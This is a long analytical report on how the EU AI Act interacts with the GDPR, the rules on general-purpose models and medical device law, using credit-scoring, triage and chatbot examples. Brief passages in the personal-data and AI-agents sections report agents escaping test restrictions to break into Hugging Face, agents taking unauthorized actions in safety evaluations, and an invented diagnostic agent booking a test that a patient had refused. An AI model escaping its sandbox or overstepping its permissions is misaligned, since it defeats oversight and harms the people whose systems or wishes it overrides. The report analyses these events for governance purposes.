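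One of their examples, a hand-over problem with a recruitment tool, applies equally to credit scoring. Suppose the vendor of a credit-scoring tool releases an update that materially changes the scores, and has to revisit its conformity assessment. The bank using the tool had assessed the old version. Neither law makes clear whether or when the bank must repeat its own assessments after a change that it did not choose and may not understand. If it doesn't, it will be lending on the basis of a risk analysis of a version it no longer uses.

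### Two impact assessments and two meanings of "high risk"

Before the bank uses the system, it will need two documents. The first is a *data protection impact assessment* under Article 35 of the GDPR, in which the bank describes the planned processing, explains why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how the bank will reduce the risks to applicants. The second is a *fundamental rights impact assessment* under Article 27 of the AI Act, which covers how and how often the bank will use the system, which groups the system affects, what harm they may suffer, who oversees the system and what happens if things go wrong. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the result of this second assessment, but it normally has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains after its precautions.

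Both duties depend on "high risk", which means something different in each law. Under the GDPR, a controller has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be in its own case. Under the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that covers a system because of its listed use or the product law that applies to it. The credit score is high risk in both senses. If the bank also mined card payments on a large scale to guess which customers were ill and target advertising at them, that would almost certainly be high risk under the GDPR, but advertising is not on the AI Act's list. Software that keeps a gas network safe can be high-risk under the AI Act without processing any personal data, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply.

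The AI Act also requires its assessment from fewer organisations than the GDPR does. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers in a few named fields, including credit scoring. A private employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk system will often have to do only the GDPR assessment. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia quotes a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The officer says that anyone who must do the fundamental rights assessment most likely must do the GDPR one too, but that the reverse is not necessarily true.

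Completing both assessments mostly adds paperwork, which the bank can reduce by building the second document on the first. A more serious weakness is that both assessments cover only the bank's own use of AI. If five banks used independent models that each wrongly rejected one creditworthy applicant in ten, all five would wrongly reject the same applicant about once in 100,000 cases. If all five used the same vendor's model on the same data, this would happen once in ten cases. Each bank could complete both assessments honestly and never learn of the shared risk, because neither article requires it to find out what its competitors use. This would be a combination failure, and comparing the legal texts for overlaps and gaps would not reveal it.

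### Personal data inside a model

The hardest problem between the two laws begins when a developer collects personal data and a model absorbs some of it. Developers of general-purpose models often collect data by *web scraping*, the automated copying of public web pages. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on how the GDPR applies to this practice, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, private developers can rely on legitimate interests, but should first consider synthetic data, define what they are looking for, filter out certain categories, and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, need a further exception. The EDPB accepts that a Court of Justice ruling on search engines may help a developer that collects such data by accident, provided the developer takes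 measures against collecting and spreading them. The deadline for comments is 30 October, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026). The draft does not cover firms that train on their own customers' data, such as a bank with old loan files, though the GDPR still applies to them.

Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts the data well. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular passages. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that memorisation is more likely with rare or unique sequences, duplicated examples and larger models, and that researchers have extracted names and contact details word for word from the language model GPT-2.

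The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, mainly addresses whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. Under the opinion, such a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set and that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Authorities judge this case by case, considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

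The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", and scale matters a lot. A chatbot that reveals someone's personal data in one answer out of a million will do so ten times a day if it gives ten million answers a day. A credit model with forty coefficients fitted to a million loans is a much easier case, since nobody could recover one borrower's history from forty numbers. A language model that the vendor tuned on customers' letters could well fail the test.

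Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on which organisation is using it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take what Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, calls a recipient-specific approach, under which the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If authorities apply this to models, the scoring model might be anonymous for the bank, which can only query it, but personal data for the vendor, which holds the parameters and the original files. The bank's duties would then depend on a technical judgement about a model whose internals only the vendor can examine.

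Opinion 28/2024 also deals with a model that a developer trained unlawfully. There are three cases:

- The model still contains personal data and the same developer goes on using it. Authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- The model still contains personal data and another firm uses it. That firm must make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.
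- The developer makes the model genuinely anonymous before anyone puts it to use. The GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the breach does not carry over. It still applies to any personal data that users later put in.

In the second case, the bank has a duty that it will struggle to perform because the evidence is in the vendor's files. The AI Act helps a little if the vendor built on a general-purpose model, because that model's provider must publish a summary of the training content. But the bank can learn little from the summary about whether the developer's balancing test was sound.

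Suppose next that the freelance designer finds out about the false default and invokes her rights. The bank can show her its record and the score, correct the record and score her again. The vendor can correct its training table. The model, however, is a set of numbers shaped by the false entry and a million others. No single number contains her default, so the vendor can't correct it by changing one. To be certain of removing the entry's influence, the vendor would have to retrain the model without it, which is cheap for a small credit model and extremely expensive for a large language model. Researchers are working on *unlearning*, ways to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model, but KC and colleagues describe it as still technically difficult.

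Graux and colleagues add a second conflict: a bank may have to erase personal data from the logs that the AI Act requires it to keep. This conflict looks smaller than they suggest, because the right to erasure does not apply where EU law requires the controller to keep the data. The conflict over the parameters remains. It is closer to an enforcement failure with a technical cause than to a scope gap, because the designer has rights and the law names who must uphold them. Authorities have a blunt remedy, since Opinion 28/2024 mentions orders to erase a dataset or even a whole model, but few would have a widely used product deleted over one wrong loan record.

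### A chain of lawful steps

Some privacy harms do not require memorised data. KC and colleagues at Truth Audit Labs in Delhi call a privacy harm *compositional* when each step is lawful on its own, every step is necessary for the harm, and together the steps move information out of the setting in which somebody shared it, against the norms of that setting and with a real effect on the person.

In one example, a cancer survivor has a right under national law not to tell insurers about her past illness. She tells a chatbot, whose memory feature she has switched on, that she fears the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. She submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates her as a higher risk.

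An auditor of the chatbot's memory would find a feature that the user had turned on, and an auditor of the insurer would find software that had assessed only what the applicant submitted. The GDPR has rules against a single company pooling data from several of its services, but here no company holds all the data. Similarly, the hiring tools pass separate audits but produce an unfair result together.

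The case is invented, and its first condition is open to doubt. The GDPR limits the reuse of data for incompatible purposes and protects health data especially strictly, so an authority might well find that the chatbot's second use of the conversation was unlawful. KC and colleagues accept that the rule on purposes covers part of the concern. If an authority did find the use unlawful, the case would be an ordinary breach that nobody had noticed. The applicant was also the only person who saw both the conversation and the draft, and could have deleted the sentence about the hospital, though most people would not have known how an insurer's software would process it. So the paper shows that such a chain is possible, but not how common it is. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, describes recent engagement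 with several global technology companies on the sort of product involved and on model training.

KC and colleagues also describe an incident where the GDPR reaches further than the AI Act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during an internal cybersecurity test, got onto the internet and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, where they obtained a small amount of private information. The AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so its rules on security and breach notification would apply to any personal data involved.

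### Listed systems that the provider declares harmless

The most likely threshold gap in the AI Act is Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, because the provider itself decides whether its system qualifies. The vendor could not use the exemption for the credit score, which profiles people, but might use it for a companion tool that reads payslips and puts incomplete applications in a separate queue. If that tool often misread freelancers' irregular invoices, their applications would stall before they were scored, and the high-risk duties would not apply to the tool.

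The provider must write down its reasons, but as Graux and colleagues observe, it has an incentive to play down the risk. The original Act also required it to register the system in a public EU database, a step the Commission proposed to drop in November 2025. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that the register lets buyers and the public check the provider's grounds, and that without it firms would be tempted to claim the exemption uncritically.

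Authorities can re-examine a classification and penalise providers that misclassify to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the system. The GDPR fills part of this gap. The bank still has to judge the payslip reader by its actual risk to applicants, however the vendor classified it, and correct errors about individuals, but it does not have to test whether the tool fails freelancers more often than employees. There can't yet be good evidence of how much harm neither law prevents, because the duties that a provider would avoid have not started.

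### Sensitive data and bias testing

To find out whether the credit score treats an ethnic minority worse, the bank has to know which applicants belong to that minority, but the GDPR in principle forbids the use of such data. If 10,000 people apply, 500 of them from the minority, and the bank approves 60% of the majority and 45% of the minority, its overall approval rate is 59.25%. That rate looks ordinary, and without data on ethnicity the bank cannot see the 15-point gap.

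Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover deployers such as the bank, and Hacker had criticised its omission of generative AI. The July 2026 amendment replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems and models.

The EDPB and the EDPS supported the extension in principle, since biased systems outside the high-risk list can also harm people. They objected that the Commission's draft required the processing only to be "necessary", where the old rule said "strictly necessary". For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted the permission limited to bias with sufficiently serious effects, and they asked for examples of such systems. They also found it unclear whether the draft allowed or required bias testing. According to Roccia,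 the adopted amendment uses "strictly necessary", as the authorities wanted.

Lawyers also disagree about what the rule does. Graux and colleagues argued that Article 10(5) creates no independent legal basis, so a firm could be expected to test for bias without a valid ground for doing so. The EDPB and the EDPS treat both the old rule and the new one as a specific case of the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. In their view, the bank has its exception but must meet all the GDPR's other conditions, and data protection authorities are the first to supervise it. This reading is more useful to a bank that wants to test its scores, and it comes from the authorities that would investigate.

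### Joint guidelines and a GDPR still under negotiation

The Commission and the EDPB have been working on joint guidelines that would settle several of these questions. Andrews reported in late 2025 that the EDPS expected them by early 2026 (*Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026, Bertuzzi quoted an EU official who promised a draft in the coming months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, and that the guidelines might let firms cover both impact assessments in one document. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

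In November 2025, alongside its Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported two of the proposed changes. One would have written into the law that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. The other would have let the Commission specify when *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names, fall outside the GDPR.

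The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation and aims to streamline AI training. Rudl (2026) describes it in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as opening personal data to AI training at the expense of data protection, and the campaign group noyb says in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* that it has massive loopholes. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The proposal was still going through the legislative process on 3 December, according to Pliauškaitė, so a developer that trains a model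 this month has to comply with the current GDPR.

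## General-purpose models and the products built on them

A start-up that rents a general-purpose model depends on the model's maker to tell it what the model does badly. If a fault in the model hurts someone in a hospital, the people applying the AI Act's rules on products need information that falls under its rules on models.

### What the maker of a general-purpose model owes

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties:

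- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, for authorities that ask
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes honouring reservations by rights holders who do not want their work mined for data
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI department

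The Act sets no minimum size for a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate text, speech, images or video.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce any risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

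### When the start-up becomes a provider

A firm that tunes someone else's model might take on a model provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Its documentation duties as a provider cover only its own changes.

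Suppose the triage start-up tunes a model that has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so that the line is at 10²⁵. The start-up has 5,000 patient letters of about 800 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and runs through them three times, which makes 12 million tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10⁷ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

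The start-up is below the threshold by a factor of about 1.4 million and would need some 21 billion letters to cross it in a single pass.

The threshold measures how much work the firm did, which is a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour has changed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tuning and prompting can make the same model behave very differently, even on tasks that look alike. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards by training it on a few thousand examples and posts the result online would not become the altered model's provider. The original maker's documentation would no longer match the altered model's behaviour, and nobody would have to write new documentation. This looks like a gap created by the threshold, although the rules on finished products still apply to anyone who builds one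 with the altered model.

Article 25 of the Act deals with products rather than models. Under it, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes that system's provider. The original provider then loses that role for the system but must help the new provider. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes.

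The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose the start-up built its triage assistant from a finished general-purpose chatbot whose terms said this. The chatbot's maker would have no duty under this paragraph to tell the start-up about known failures. If the start-up had instead rented the model underneath the chatbot, the Act would require a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access, and such a statement would not remove that duty. The same company may sell both, so a start-up's right to information can depend on whether it chose the chatbot or the model.

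### Following a fault from the model to the ward

Take the model that misreads a regional dialect, and suppose that the model company's own tests have shown this. The facts have to travel several steps to protect a patient, and they can get lost at each:

- **From model company to start-up.** The company has to disclose limitations, but it may protect trade secrets. If it releases the model under an open licence with its parameters public, it doesn't owe this documentation at all, unless the model carries systemic risk. The written agreement under Article 25 does cover open general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how a developer would negotiate one with everybody who downloads a file. Like the other high-risk duties, the agreement is also not yet compulsory.
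- **From start-up to hospital.** The hospital gets the start-up's instructions for use and has no right to the model company's documentation. If the start-up tested the assistant only on standard speech, it may not realise that a line about dialects matters in this town.
- **From hospital back to model company.** A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the start-up and the authorities. The articles on deployers and incident reports do not oblige anyone to tell the model company. National authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, which supervises the models, so the news may arrive by that longer route. Ordinary misrankings that nobody counts as serious will not.
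- **To other firms using the same model.** Nothing in these articles requires the start-up to warn another firm whose product has inherited the fault.

An authority investigating the assistant can ask the AI Office for facts about the model that the authority tried and failed to get itself. The AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Fewer parties are involved when one company makes both the model and the product, and the AI Office is now the only supervisor for most such systems.

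Blame is also hard to trace. Under American product liability law, the maker of a component is normally liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. That works for a brake pad, which doesn't change when it is fitted to a car. Wang and colleagues observe that tuning does change the component, so a court would have to work out which change, by which firm, caused the patient's ranking. They expect this to make cases longer and more expensive, but they don't think it excuses upstream companies, which are few and control access to their models.

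### Twenty jurisdictions and the missing duty on developers

The EU is unusual in regulating models at all. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with nineteen countries, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Canada, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official texts for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded the absence of rules as a finding when a completed search found none, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

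The paper identifies 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 relevant provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allowed or required self-assessment and six were binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper's summary contradicts this count by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds developers in this way. Even in the EU, the most detailed instructions for managing systemic risk are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it.

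These counts are fairly solid because they rest on quotable texts, but the researchers had to decide what to count. A law generally qualified only if it defined general-purpose AI or something similar, or addressed a risk specific to it. The researchers acknowledge that the EU's full marks partly reflect their framework, much of which they borrowed from the AI Act and international principles. To test one of their choices, they dropped twelve documents that had qualified only because they defined generative AI, and the main pattern became clearer.

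A blank in the study's table does not mean that no law applies. The table shows no duty to report serious incidents in Canada, yet Canadian law already requires reports of medical device incidents and serious privacy breaches. The study shows that most of these countries have no binding rule for the makers of general-purpose models. Other laws may still cover harm from those models, because much of the law that covers AI never mentions it, as the two Finnish lawyers noted about hiring tools.

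### AI agents in a matrix of six regimes

*AI agents*, which plan a task and carry it out by using other software, strain these rules more than chatbots do. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, examined how far existing rules reach the different parts of an AI system. They divided the system into eight layers: source data, the model, its output, retrieval (documents the system looks up as it works), memory (what it keeps between sessions), the agent that plans and delegates, the actions it takes in other software, and feedback (results that return as new data). They then scored six regimes on each layer from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that no provision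 reaches the layer, 1 means indirect reach or voluntary guidance, 2 means a general duty, and 3 means a specific and enforceable duty.

| Regime | Source data | Retrieval | Model | Output | Memory | Agent | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India, data protection act and rules | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| US federal and state law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
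| China, internet regulator's rules | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NIST risk framework (US, voluntary) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary standard) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The agent layer scores zero in four of the six regimes. The book illustrates why this matters with MedScan AI, an invented product that reads chest X-rays and, in some Indian clinics with no doctor on duty, orders follow-up tests itself. In the example, it retrieves a note that the patient declines further testing but books the test anyway. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that its maker could have satisfied every applicable rule, and that none of those rules would have prevented or recorded the mistake.

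The three authors describe the scores as their own reading rather than a measurement, and give the basis for each so that others can change it. Some scores do need changing, since voluntary guidance earns a one on their scale but the voluntary NIST framework gets two threes. Capping both voluntary regimes at one lowers the average for the first four layers from 1.9 to 1.5 and the average for the last four from 1.0 to 0.9, which narrows the gap between them by more than a quarter. The table also compares jurisdictions unevenly. India gets a two for memory because its data protection law limits how long firms may keep data, while the EU gets a one because the table leaves out the GDPR, which sets the same kind of limit, and it leaves out EU device law as well.

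The EU's score of zero for agents is also debatable. The AI Act defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily covers agents. Its monitoring rules for high-risk systems require providers, where relevant, to analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. Darapaneni and colleagues say that an agent chaining several companies' systems has no provider for the whole chain, but a hospital that assembled such a chain and put it into service under its own name would probably count as its provider. A lawyer could reasonably give the EU a one, perhaps a two. If all four zeros became ones, the agent layer would average 1.0, the same as memory.

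None of the six regimes has a rule about delegated authority. They do not specify, for example, which tests an AI agent may order by itself, who can authorize it to do so, or whether it must record whose instructions it followed. General oversight duties may cover a particular case, but they do not give a hospital specific answers to these questions.

### When somebody has to report an incident

Regulators learn about faults in working systems mostly through compulsory reports, and each law has its own trigger for reporting. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will take practical effect only when the high-risk classification starts to apply. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 (DORA) covers the computer systems of financial firms.

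| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller to data protection authority | 72 hours |
| EU medical device rules | A device problem that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | Manufacturer to device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
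| DORA | A major IT incident at a financial firm | The firm to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Provider to market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
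| AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Model provider to AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

For medical devices, the incident report required by the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries. This reduces duplicate reporting without leaving a gap.

Suppose that in September 2028 intruders break into the model company's service for a weekend. At the hospital they read patients' complaints and scramble the rankings, and a man having a heart attack dies in the waiting room. At a bank, the loan assistant built on the same model stops working for two days. The hospital has to report to the data protection authority, the start-up to the device authority, the bank to its financial supervisor, and the model company to the AI Office. That makes at least four reports, each covering part of the break-in.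 Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of their twenty jurisdictions whose job is to put such reports together. They do note that financial resilience rules make a firm review its own incidents together to look for a common cause.

Suppose forty advice charities run chatbots that help tenants facing eviction, all built on the same general-purpose model, which is too small for the systemic-risk presumption. The model gives the wrong deadline for an appeal in 4% of answers. If each chatbot answers 250 such questions a year, ten tenants per charity get the wrong date, or 400 in all, and some of them lose their homes. Nobody has to report this, because no personal data have leaked, the service never went down, the chatbot isn't a medical device, and advice from a charity isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A tenant might sue for bad advice, but each charity would probably hear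 one or two complaints and put them down to bad luck.

Schwab and colleagues describe this weakness in general terms. When a country uses older channels for reporting AI failures, the older triggers still apply, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however serious it is. The forty charities fall into a threshold gap because they are below the thresholds for both of the AI Act's reporting duties. Lowering the thresholds would also have a drawback, since a duty to report every wrong answer would overwhelm the authorities.

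### Regulating the model or regulating the use

Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should mostly leave general-purpose models alone and regulate what people do with them. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and find bugs in software, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. The uses share only technical facts about the model, such as how much computing went into it. Rules aimed at the model therefore cover many uses but do little about the dangers of each.

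Testing has the same problem. An evaluator of a credit-scoring model knows the model's task, the range of applicants and the right answers, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model's performance at the triage desk depends on the start-up's tuning, the wording of its instructions and the nurse using it, none of which are in place when the model company runs its evaluation.

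Technical thresholds also encourage evasion. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods also alter the crops' genes and, in the view of Wang and colleagues, may be no safer. A developer might likewise find a way to build a powerful model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A crude threshold could also catch a harmless climate model that uses a huge amount of computation. The AI Act avoids this second problem because its threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

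The case for regulating models is that some faults are easier for the company that made the model to find, and only that company can repair them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, and each of 500 firms building on it tests its own product on 200 cases. Each firm has an 18% chance of seeing the fault at all, and a firm that did see it would have no reason to think it was more than a fluke. A model company that ran 100,000 tests would expect to see it about a hundred times. It could also retrain the model, which a firm that only rents access cannot do.

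Rules on use also tend to be enforced late, because an authority can act only after somebody has broken them, whereas it can test for a capability before a model is released. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues classified, 90 banned a use and only 24 a capability. Their example is a model that can produce sexual images of children. The developer's choice of training data and safeguards determines whether the model can do this, but people can then make the images anywhere it is available.

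The two sides are closer than they sound, because Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties when rules on use would be impractical, the danger is severe and plausibly comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Abuse images probably meet all three conditions. The misread dialect doesn't meet the first, because a hospital can test for it with its own patients if someone tells it to look. For a fault like that, requiring the model company to pass on its test results makes more sense than banning the model, so the trade-secret exception is more worrying than the exact number of operations.

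## Medical device rules in the EU and the United States

The misreading of the dialect is more likely to be discovered if the triage assistant is a medical device, because its maker must then produce evidence about the finished product. Whether it counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the start-up claims about it.

### The maker's stated purpose

In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. Evidence of that intent includes the instructions and sales material, as under the AI Act, and also the label and the maker's clinical evaluation. The American definition is similar. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns makers that a product's functions, as well as its advertising, can bring it under FDA oversight if they suggest clinical decision-making or urgent use.

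The version of the triage assistant that estimates how ill patients are is probably a medical device in the United States as well as in the EU. The version that only orders the queue may fall outside the definition in both, because Congress has excluded administrative software from the American one. This outcome is less certain in the United States, since moving people with chest pain to the front involves something like a clinical judgement, even if the software is sold as administrative.

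A general chatbot is usually not a medical device, because its maker offers it for any task and claims no medical purpose. People still often ask it about their symptoms, and it can answer much as a regulated product would. The preamble to the EU's device regulation excludes general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it.

A chatbot that answers a million questions about symptoms a day and wrongly tells one person in 1,000 to stay at home would give 1,000 bad answers a day. A triage assistant with the same error rate in a hospital that sees 200 patients a day would make one such mistake every five days. Yet only the assistant's maker has to run a device surveillance system and report serious cases to a device authority. Still, a test based on how people use a product would turn search engines and medical textbooks into devices, so lawmakers seem unlikely to give up the purpose test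 altogether.

### Classes and outside assessors in the EU

EU law sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It belongs in IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in Class I. An assistant that overlooks sepsis can contribute to a death, so the start-up would need a strong argument for any class below IIb.

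Makers of ordinary Class I software declare its compliance themselves. From Class IIa upwards, a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, audits the maker's quality management and reads its technical files. Before issuing a certificate, it must read the files for at least one representative device per category in Class IIa, or per group of similar devices in Class IIb. If the start-up sold five Class IIa products in the same category, the notified body could read one file and sample the others later.

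*MDCG 2025-6*, a question-and-answer paper endorsed jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the AI Act's board of member states, explains how device law and the AI Act fit together. The paper is not binding, and the July 2026 amendment has superseded its dates, but its account of classification still holds. Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply depends on the device's class, which the AI Act never changes. The duties cover devices in Class IIa and above, and the few Class I devices that need a notified body, such as those with a measuring function.

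Devices that a hospital makes and uses itself need no notified body if they meet certain conditions, so they are not high-risk by this route. A hospital data team that built a tool to read chest X-rays could therefore avoid both the outside assessment and the high-risk duties that a start-up would face for the same tool. This is a threshold gap. MDCG acknowledged the "inherent possible risks" and promised more guidance. A triage assistant built in-house would probably still be high-risk, because emergency triage is also on the AI Act's own list of high-risk uses.

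### AI Act duties with and without a counterpart

The same assessor can check both sets of requirements, and the maker can keep one quality system and one technical file. In content, the two laws overlap a good deal:

| Subject | EU device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process over the product's life | Mostly a duplicate, extended to risks to fundamental rights |
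| Quality management | Required | Mostly a duplicate, with extra procedures for data |
| Evidence of performance | Clinical evaluation on data that represent the intended patients | Tests against measures and thresholds that the maker sets beforehand |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Defences against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| Training data | Little about training as such | Detailed rules on quality, and a search for bias |
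| Human oversight | Safe and usable design | An explicit duty to design for oversight |
| Logs | No general equivalent | Automatic recording of events |
| Fundamental rights | No equivalent | Checks on discrimination and other effects on rights |
| Monitoring after sale | The maker collects data and reports incidents | Attention to interactions with other AI systems; hospitals must monitor use and inform the maker |

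Bias falls partly under both laws. Suppose 95% of patients with dangerous conditions speak the standard language and the other 5% speak a dialect. If the assistant recognises 91% of dangerous cases in the first group and only 71% in the second, it still recognises 90% overall. A device assessor might catch this, because MDCG expects clinical data to cover the relevant groups of patients and to show where the model underperforms. But the assessor judges whether the product is safe and effective for its purpose, and a good average helps the maker show that it is. The AI Act requires the maker to look for the bias and take steps against it.

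Effects on rights do not have even this partial coverage. A triage assistant could rank patients accurately by urgency but also ask about their immigration status, causing some to leave before they see a nurse. Its clinical figures would still look excellent because they would not include those patients.

### Why devices stayed under both laws

Device makers had asked lawmakers to put the AI requirements into device law so that they would not have to comply with a second statute. MedTech Europe, the industry's main European association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the device regulations are already rigorous, and that another layer would add work and slow patients' access to new products without raising standards. The European Parliament was sympathetic, and its amendments of March 2026 would have moved every law in Section A of Annex I, including device law, to Section B, according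 to *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) by the Portuguese institute IPN. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe denied that this would weaken protection, saying that the requirements for human oversight, data governance and logging would remain and that device assessors would check them along with everything else.

The campaign group Health Action International takes the opposite view in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argues that medical AI would keep its "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it, because their replacements would depend on later legal acts and standards with no guaranteed date or scope. This argument is stronger on timing, because European standards for high-risk AI are already late and the obligations would protect nobody until they had been copied into another law.

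Negotiators failed to agree on 28 April and reached a deal on the night of 6 May. According to MedTech Europe, the Council insisted on parallel requirements and won, while negotiators exempted industrial AI after pressure from Germany. The preamble to the European Union's amendment gives a legal reason for keeping the AI Act's requirements alongside product law, namely that they address risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. MDCG had also found that the device regulations do not explicitly address such risks. This weakens the claim that the AI Act adds nothing, though the paperwork may still be heavy. The high-risk duties have not yet applied to any device, so neither side has evidence from practice.

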